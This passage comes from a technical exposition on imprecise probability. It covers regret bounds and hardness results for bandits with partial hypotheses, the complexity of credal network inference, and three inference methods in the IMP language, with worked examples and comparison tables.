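The simpler algorithm describes each arm and its expected outcome together as one vector, (1, *x*, *y*). The vectors that satisfy the true equations lie in a flat subspace. If the learner could observe expected outcomes exactly, each surprising observation would reveal a new direction of this subspace, and the surprises would soon stop. But it sees only random outcomes, so it plays each arm *n* times and averages the outcomes, which leaves an error of about 1/√*n*. It stores what it knows as an ellipsoid, which starts as a ball of radius 1/√*n*. Each block of *n* rounds then has the following steps.

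1. For every arm *x*, consider the expected outcomes *y* for which (1, *x*, *y*) lies inside the ellipsoid. These are the learner's current guess at what nature can do.
2. If some arm has no such outcomes, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm with the best worst case over its guessed outcomes.
3. Play that arm *n* times and average the outcomes.
4. If the resulting vector lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid in its direction. Otherwise, leave the ellipsoid as it is.

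The algorithm is optimistic because it assumes that nature can produce only outcomes that the ellipsoid already covers. With high probability, every point of the ellipsoid is within about 1/√*n* of the true subspace. The assumed outcomes are therefore almost permitted, and the algorithm's estimate of an arm's worst case can fall below the true value by only about 1/√*n*.

If a block does not change the ellipsoid, the average outcome was among the guessed ones, so the learner earned at least the worst case it had expected. It had chosen the arm for which this was highest, so it lost at most about 1/√*n* per round, or *T*/√*n* over the whole game. A block that does change the ellipsoid may cost up to about *n*, but each change increases the ellipsoid's volume by a constant factor, so only about log *n* of them can occur. Total regret is therefore about

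$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Setting *n* to *T*^(2/3) makes both terms equal to *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means blocks of 10,000 rounds.

Choosing an arm is the computationally hard step, since it means finding a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum, as with natural extension. The resulting single maximization is not convex, but it has only nine quadratic constraints, regardless of the problem's dimension. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

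With blocks of fixed length, the learner keeps playing an arm long after the outcomes have shown that its guess was wrong. The improved algorithm lets nature choose any outcome in the ball but adds a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It checks the running average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence of a surprise is strong enough. This reduces regret to $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$. For a million rounds, the main term falls from 10,000 to 1,000, although the constants and logarithms may matter as much at that scale. No learner can achieve a better power of $T$, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret proportional to $\sqrt T$.

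Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the *T*^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, and that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √*T* from their notes. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, and the two researchers revised them over several rounds.

### Where learning becomes intractable

Small changes to this special case make it NP-hard. An efficient learner would then yield efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The table lists the cases that Kosoy and Pathak settle. A simplex generalizes a triangle to any number of dimensions, and a polytope is any bounded shape with flat faces.

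| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | *Cy* + *Bx* + *d* = 0 | yes |
| Simplex | Ball | the same | yes, by running Exp3 on the corners |
| Ball | Simplex | the same | NP-hard |
| Polytope | Ball | the same | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | *C* also varies linearly with the arm | NP-hard |

The proof for a simplex of outcomes uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the constructed bandit, each point has two nonnegative outcome coordinates. The arm fixes the difference between them, and the reward is the sum of all the coordinates. Nature minimizes the reward by setting the smaller coordinate of each pair to zero, so each pair contributes the absolute value of its difference. Maximizing a sum of absolute values means choosing a sign for each point, and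 the signs for the best arm divide the points into two groups with the most links between them.

This is a serious limitation, because a simplex is the natural outcome space when there are finitely many possible outcomes, such as the colours in Ellsberg's urn. The proof rules out a general efficient method unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, contrary to common belief. It concerns only the worst case and needs the number of outcomes to grow, so typical problems and small ones may still be tractable.

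A polytope of arms is hard because it can have far more corners than faces. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and about a million corners, and in the constructed problem each corner is again a division of a network. When the matrix *C* can vary with the arm, the problem is hard even if each arm leaves nature only one possible expected outcome, the same under every hypothesis. The difficulty then comes entirely from finding the best arm, not from uncertainty. Kosoy's thesis allows such equations, so a regret bound can hold for a problem that no efficient learner can solve.

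In all three hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. An efficient learner could be used to find the best arm: simulate nature's worst response to each arm, let the learner play against the simulation, and pick the arm it chose in a random round. If the learner's average regret is low, that arm is probably close to the best.

Planning can also be easy when learning is hard. In Kosoy and Pathak's last example, the hypothesis is a hidden group of *k* points, and an arm is a guess at the group. Nature shows a network that must link every pair in the hidden group but may contain any other links. The reward is the fraction of pairs in the guessed group that are linked. Anyone who knows the hidden group can pick it. A learner who sees the same network every round has to find *k* points that are all linked to one another, which is another NP-hard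 problem. With *k* = 10, a group with one missing link gives a reward of 44/45 every round, so the learner's regret keeps growing until it finds a complete group.

### What a regret bound leaves to the designer

Partial hypotheses weaken the realizability assumption but do not remove it, because the class must still contain a true hypothesis. A designer can ensure this by adding the vacuous hypothesis, which allows nature to do anything, but if no other hypothesis in the class is true, the regret guarantee is trivial. For the robot with two routes, this hypothesis would allow any chance of success from 0 to 1 on each route. The benchmark would then be zero, so even a robot that dropped every tray would have no regret.

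A useful hypothesis has to be loose enough to be true and tight enough to have a good worst case. For the traffic lights, Kosoy suggests starting from a mathematical model or a simulation and separating the parameters that stay roughly constant from those that fluctuate unpredictably. The learner can then estimate the constant ones. But someone has to decide which parameters to treat as constant. If the total number of trips to the beach and cinema rises every summer, a hypothesis that treats it as constant is false, and the regret bound no longer applies.

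The guarantees also assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, people can remember how the robot behaved in earlier episodes, but every episode starts from the same state and under the same true hypothesis. A robot that damages its arm while exploring could violate this assumption, because it may never again be able to do what that hypothesis describes.

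## What inference costs, and which restrictions make it cheap

To calculate bounds from a model, an agent has to sum over outcomes, as with exact probabilities, and also search for the distribution that makes the sum as small or as large as possible.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 after a rainy day and between 0.2 and 0.4 after a dry day. Today is rainy, and each later day's probabilities can be anywhere in their ranges, separately from the others. A 30-day forecast needs 59 credal sets, one for tomorrow and two for each day after that. Each set has two extreme distributions, which combine into 2⁵⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, exact models, and each model has about a billion (2³⁰) possible weather histories. These models are enough to find the lowest and highest probability of an event, because the event's probability changes linearly with each chance of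 rain when the others are fixed.

In this case she can avoid the search by working backwards. To find the upper probability of rain in two days, she first takes the highest chance of rain on the second day, which is 0.8 after rain and 0.4 after a dry day. She then picks the chance of rain tomorrow that makes the result largest, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The lower probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. For 30 days she makes 59 small choices instead of comparing 2⁵⁹ models. This works because she can make each choice without looking at the others, but in many networks the choices interact.

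### Searching and counting

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Mauá and Cozman (2020) review the results for strong independence and explain the classes involved in *Thirty years of credal networks*. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains problems of searching for a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. PP contains problems of counting, such as deciding whether more than half of all cases have some property. A problem is *hard* for a class if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for the whole class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

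Deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is PP-complete in a general Bayesian network. In a general credal network under strong independence, deciding whether an upper probability exceeds a threshold is NP^PP-complete. The class NP^PP includes search problems in which checking each candidate may require solving counting problems.

The proof by Mauá and colleagues amounts to building a circuit whose inputs are fair coins and switches the agent knows nothing about. The inputs feed into "and", "or" and "not" gates, and the last gate lights a lamp. The upper probability that the lamp lights is above 1/2 exactly when some setting of the switches lights it for more than half of the coin results. Finding such a setting requires a search, and testing each one requires counting the coin results that light the lamp. With 20 switches and 20 coins, the obvious method checks about a million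 coin results for each of about a million settings.

Epistemic irrelevance does not make this problem easier. It allows the switches to be correlated, but a correlated choice is a mixture of fixed settings, and no mixture does better than the best setting in it. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014) use this equivalence in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* to show that general networks are equally hard under both notions.

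Leaving some probabilities qualitative does not make inference easier in general either. *Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2012) finds the same worst-case complexity for networks that mix numerical and qualitative statements. But restricting where the imprecision occurs can help. A *polytree* is a network with at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. According to *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012), inference with two-valued variables takes essentially the same amount of computation as in a Bayesian network of the same shape if all the parts with loops have exact probabilities and the parts fit together as a polytree.

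### Why trees can be hard

A *tree* is a polytree in which no variable has more than one parent. Exact probabilities are easy to handle in trees, but credal sets may not be.

For example, suppose one of three equally likely suspects, A, B and C, has committed a burglary. A form about the burglar lists three traits, all ticked. Nobody knows whether a tick means "yes" or "no", and the meaning may differ from trait to trait. The table gives the probability of each trait if a given suspect is guilty.

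| Trait | If A is guilty | If B is guilty | If C is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Tall | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Bearded | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1/2 |

To find the highest possible probability that C is guilty, we have to compare different readings of the ticks. If every tick means "yes", the form has probability 1/135 if A is guilty, 64/135 if B is guilty and 1/8 if C is guilty, so the probability that C is guilty is about 0.21. If the last tick means "no", the form has probability 8/135 whether A or B is guilty and still 1/8 if C is, so the probability that C is guilty rises to about 0.51.

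No other reading of the ticks gives C a higher probability. The form's probability under C is always 1/8, and its probabilities under A and B always have the same product, so their sum is smallest, and C is most probable, when they are equal. Each tick counts against either A or B, by a factor of 2, 4 or 8 depending on the trait. To make the two probabilities equal, the agent has to divide these factors into two groups with the same product, here 2 × 4 and 8. With a long list of arbitrary factors, taking logarithms turns this into the *partition problem* of dividing numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard.

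Mauá and colleagues use a more careful version of this construction to prove that inference in trees is NP-hard under strong independence, even if one variable has three values and all the others have two.

The problem becomes easy if C has an alibi. To find the highest probability that B is guilty, the agent reads every tick against A, which gives 64/65. She can settle each tick separately because there is no longer a third suspect whose probability depends on the balance between A and B.

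The *2U algorithm*, which Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published in 1998, calculates exact bounds in polynomial time for any polytree of two-valued variables under strong independence. Because the credal set for a two-valued variable is just an interval, the algorithm can pass intervals through the network. It does not extend to three-valued variables unless P equals NP. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) includes a proof that inference in polytrees is NP-hard under strong independence, and Mauá and colleagues show that three values per variable are enough to make it hard under either notion of independence.

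### Trees under epistemic irrelevance

Under epistemic irrelevance, the meaning of a tick can depend on who the burglar is. The agent can therefore read every tick against whichever of A and B she is considering as the burglar. The form then has probability 1/135 whether A or B is guilty, and C's upper probability of guilt is about 0.89 instead of 0.51.

The wider bound is much easier to find. With 30 traits, she chooses how to read each tick separately for each suspect, which takes 90 small choices. Under strong independence, she must use the same reading of each tick for all three suspects, and there are about a billion combinations of readings.

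Gert de Cooman, Filip Hermans, Alessandro Antonucci and Marco Zaffalon turned this separation into a general algorithm in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets*. It works from the leaves of the tree to the root. At each variable, it combines the results from the branches below, then finds the worst case in the local credal set for each value of the parent. To condition on evidence, it finds the price at which a called-off bet has lower expectation zero, as in the generalized Bayes rule. Its running time is proportional to the number of variables, and each variable can have any finite number of values. De Cooman and his co-authors also tried the algorithm on online character recognition and called the results encouraging.

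The table gives the main results that Mauá and colleagues collected in 2014. In a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states produces observations. In a naive Bayes network, one variable is the only parent of all the others.

| Network and question | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes network | polynomial | polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model, last hidden state | polynomial | polynomial |
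| Tree, no evidence | polynomial | polynomial |
| Tree, with evidence | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Polytree, two values per variable | polynomial | unknown |
| Polytree, three values per variable | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any network | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

In the first three rows, the two notions also give the same bounds. In the fourth row, the notion that is easier to compute with gives wider bounds. These are still safe for an agent who believes in strong independence, because the epistemic extension always contains the strong one, so she can use the algorithm for trees as a quick outer estimate. An agent who has no grounds for strong independence cannot use 2U in the same way, because its bounds may be too narrow for her.

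Neither notion always takes less computation, and researchers have not studied the two equally. De Bock pointed out in 2017 that very few algorithms existed for epistemic irrelevance, so the lack of an algorithm for a problem does not show that the problem is hard.

### Settling for less

Inference in a credal network can be hard even when the network is nearly a tree. Variable elimination, a standard method for Bayesian networks, sums out one variable at a time. The computation it needs depends mainly on the network's *treewidth*, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. *CREPO* (2021), a collection of test problems for credal network algorithms, explains that in a credal network, the method has to repeat each step for every element of the credal sets involved.

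If each variable also has a limited number of values, an algorithm can approximate the bounds under strong independence to within any chosen error ε, in time polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε. Mauá and colleagues report that without this limit, no efficient method can guarantee a maximum error, even for polytrees, unless P equals NP. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) addresses safe outer bounds for chains.

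The amount of computation also depends on how the credal set is described. Suppose a variable has 21 outcomes and the agent knows only that each of the first 20 has probability at most 1/21. These 20 limits define a credal set with 2²⁰, or about a million, corners. An algorithm that needs a list of corners may be impractical here, even if it is fast relative to the length of that list.

Choosing an option is no easier than finding bounds. Mauá and Cozman cite a proof that a fast way to check whether an option is maximal or E-admissible would also give a fast way to solve any inference problem in a credal network. They also describe an easier problem, which De Bock and colleagues studied. Given a decision from an exact Bayesian network, the problem is to check whether any other decision becomes admissible when the network's probabilities vary slightly. This takes about as much computation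 as ordinary inference in the exact network.

### Inference in IMP

IMP, Liell-Cock and Staton's language with named unknowns, has the same difficulty as strong independence, because unknowns with different names vary separately. It first turns a program into *binary decision diagrams*, which are graphs of true-or-false formulas. Each diagram describes when the program returns a particular result. A node tests one coin or one unknown and has an arrow for each of the two outcomes, and the arrows eventually lead to "true" or "false". Identical parts of a diagram share their nodes, so it can be much smaller than a list of all cases.

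To find a probability, IMP gives "true" the value 1 and "false" the value 0, and calculates the value of every other node from the two nodes it points to:

$$V = w_0 V_0 + w_1 V_1.$$

A coin that lands heads with probability *p* has weights 1 − *p* and *p*. An unknown has weights 1 − *a* and *a*, with *a* left free. In the two-lamp example, the coin makes no difference when there is one shared switch, so the diagram for red has a single node and the probability of red is *a*. With two separate switches, the diagram has three nodes and the probability is ½*a* + ½*b*.

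Taking the larger of the two values at every unknown in a single pass can overestimate the upper probability. If the diagram tests a fair coin before an unknown switch, this method lets the switch's setting depend on the coin. The upper probability that they match is then 1 instead of 1/2, as it was when credal sets were chained in the standard way with the coin first. Liell-Cock and Staton avoid this by fixing the unknowns before each pass, and they offer three ways to do inference.

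*Enumeration* tries every assignment of 0 or 1 to the unknowns and runs one pass for each. The smallest and largest results are the exact bounds, but *k* unknowns require 2^*k* passes. Computing tight bounds is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. This result concerns the worst case, so Liell-Cock and Staton slightly overstate it when they write that it leaves no way around the exponential growth. For example, the forecaster found exact bounds with 59 unknowns by working backwards.

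*Gradient search* calculates a probability or expected score together with its slope in each unknown, all in one pass. It starts with every unknown at 0.5 and moves repeatedly in the direction that improves the result. Every value it finds comes from some distribution in the credal set, so it never reports bounds that are too wide, but it can report bounds that are too narrow. For two unknown switches, the probability that they match is

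$$ab + (1-a)(1-b),$$

with slopes 2*b* − 1 and 2*a* − 1. Both slopes are zero at the starting point, so the search never moves and reports exactly 1/2 for both bounds, although the true bounds are 0 and 1. Starting again from random points is the usual remedy, but it does not guarantee the right answer.

In the paper's own example, the robot can now also move backwards, and gradient search gives a worst expected score of 4.5 after two moves. But the probabilities and scores printed in the paper only allow expected scores between −2.5 and 3.52. The lowest expected score occurs when the robot has a low chance of moving forwards on each move and no chance of moving backwards. It then reaches the other side with probability 0.25 and stops in the middle with probability 0.5.

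*Interval propagation* gives both weights of every unknown the range from 0 to 1 and finds bounds in a single pass. The result always contains the true bounds, but it can be much too wide, because the method forgets that the two weights add up to 1. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 if a switch is on and 0.4 if it is off. The true bounds are 0.4 and 0.7, but interval propagation gives

$$[0,1] \times 0.7 + [0,1] \times 0.4 = [0,\ 1.1].$$

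The upper end uses a weight of 1 for both positions of the switch, and the lower end uses 0 for both. For the first robot, which crosses the road with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81, the same rule gives a range of 0 to 2.25, which is useless because every probability already lies between 0 and 1.

Taking the smaller lower end and the larger upper end at each unknown would repair this. It would give the right answer for the first robot and still be safe, since letting an unknown respond to earlier results only adds possibilities. But IMP also loses information by treating each result of the program separately. For the two lamps with one shared switch, the expected score is exactly 0, but interval propagation gives −5 to 5 because it combines the highest probability of green, which scores 10, with the lowest probability of blue, which scores −10, and vice versa.

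| Method | Passes over the diagrams | Reported bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 2^*k* | exact |
| Gradient search | one for each step | never too wide, possibly too narrow |
| Interval propagation | one | never too narrow, possibly too wide |

The last two methods are useful together. If they give the same bounds, those bounds must be exact.

Liell-Cock and Staton compare the running times of three methods on a version of Ellsberg's urn with *N* colours. One colour has probability 1/*N*, and *N* − 2 unknown choices divide the rest among the other colours. Each choice either picks the next colour or moves on, and the last colour comes up only if every choice moves on. They calculate bounds on the last colour's probability for *N* from 2 to 15. For 15 colours, enumeration needs 2¹³ = 8,192 passes. The other two methods take polynomial time, but one of them, gradient search, is accurate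 only up to nine colours.

That limit probably arises because the slopes become very small. The last colour's probability is (*N* − 1)/*N* multiplied by one factor for each choice, and each factor starts at 0.5. Its initial slope in each unknown is about 0.014 for nine colours and 0.0002 for fifteen, so a search with a fixed number of steps may stop long before it reaches the bound.

The benchmark also makes interval propagation look better than it is. The last colour's diagram uses only one of each unknown's two weights, so ignoring the fact that the two add up to 1 does not affect the result, and the method gives the exact bounds of 0 and (*N* − 1)/*N*. The test therefore shows how fast the method is, but not how loose its bounds can be. Liell-Cock and Staton say that performance was not their emphasis.

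### Which restrictions survive updating and joining

A representation that needs little computation is less useful if the agent has to switch to another one whenever she learns something or combines two beliefs. Probability intervals have this problem because they cannot always express the updated belief exactly. Suppose three outcomes each have a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and a fourth has the rest. If the agent learns that the fourth did not happen, none of the remaining three can be more than three times as probable as another. The tightest intervals for the three are 1/7 to 3/5, but these also allow the probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, where the first is four times the last.

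Joining also takes the agent outside this class. If two coins each have a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, strong independence gives each of the four joint outcomes a range of 0.16 to 0.36. The lower probability that the coins match is 0.48 under strong independence, but only 0.32 when computed from these ranges alone.

Conditioning a possibility distribution by Dempster's rule gives another possibility distribution, because nested sets stay nested when each is intersected with the evidence. Joining possibility distributions under strong independence does not always give a possibility distribution. If rain and wind each have probability at least 0.6, "rain without wind" and "wind without rain" both have upper probability 0.4. A possibility distribution would also give 0.4 to "exactly one of them", but the upper probability of that event is 0.48.

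Credal networks can be joined by adding arrows, but conditioning links their local credal sets. In the earlier example of suspects A and B, suppose the probability of a tick is between 0.1 and 1 whether or not the burglar is left-handed. After a tick, the probability that A is guilty and left-handed is at most 0.30 under strong independence, but a new network with separate bounds on the culprit and on left-handedness would allow 0.53. Under epistemic irrelevance, these upper bounds are 0.67 and 0.76.

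In the table, *n* is the number of outcomes and *k* the number of unknowns.

| Representation | What it can express | Closed under conditioning? | Closed under joining? | Cost of a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | exact probabilities only | yes | yes | PP-complete, but polynomial for small treewidth |
| Possibility distribution | nested evidence | yes, by Dempster's rule | not under strong independence | at most *n* comparisons |
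| Probability intervals | a range for each outcome | no | not under strong independence | one sum over at most *n* outcomes |
| Belief function | evidence for sets of outcomes | yes, by Dempster's rule | yes, by multiplying masses | one sum over at most 2^*n* − 1 sets |
| Credal set given by linear constraints | any bounds on finitely many gambles | yes | yes, but strong independence may need many more constraints | a linear program with *n* unknown probabilities |
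| Credal network, strong independence | local credal sets and a graph | no | yes, but joining can create loops | NP^PP-complete, but polynomial for two-valued polytrees |
| Credal tree, epistemic irrelevance | local credal sets and a tree | no | only if no variable gains a second parent | proportional to the number of variables |
| Named unknowns | finitely many settings, with shared or separate unknowns | yes, setting by setting | yes, in any order for independent steps | 2^*k* passes for exact bounds |
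| Infradistribution with finitely many corner pairs | credal sets and payoffs in other branches | yes, given those payoffs | yes, but the order can matter | one sum over outcomes for each pair |
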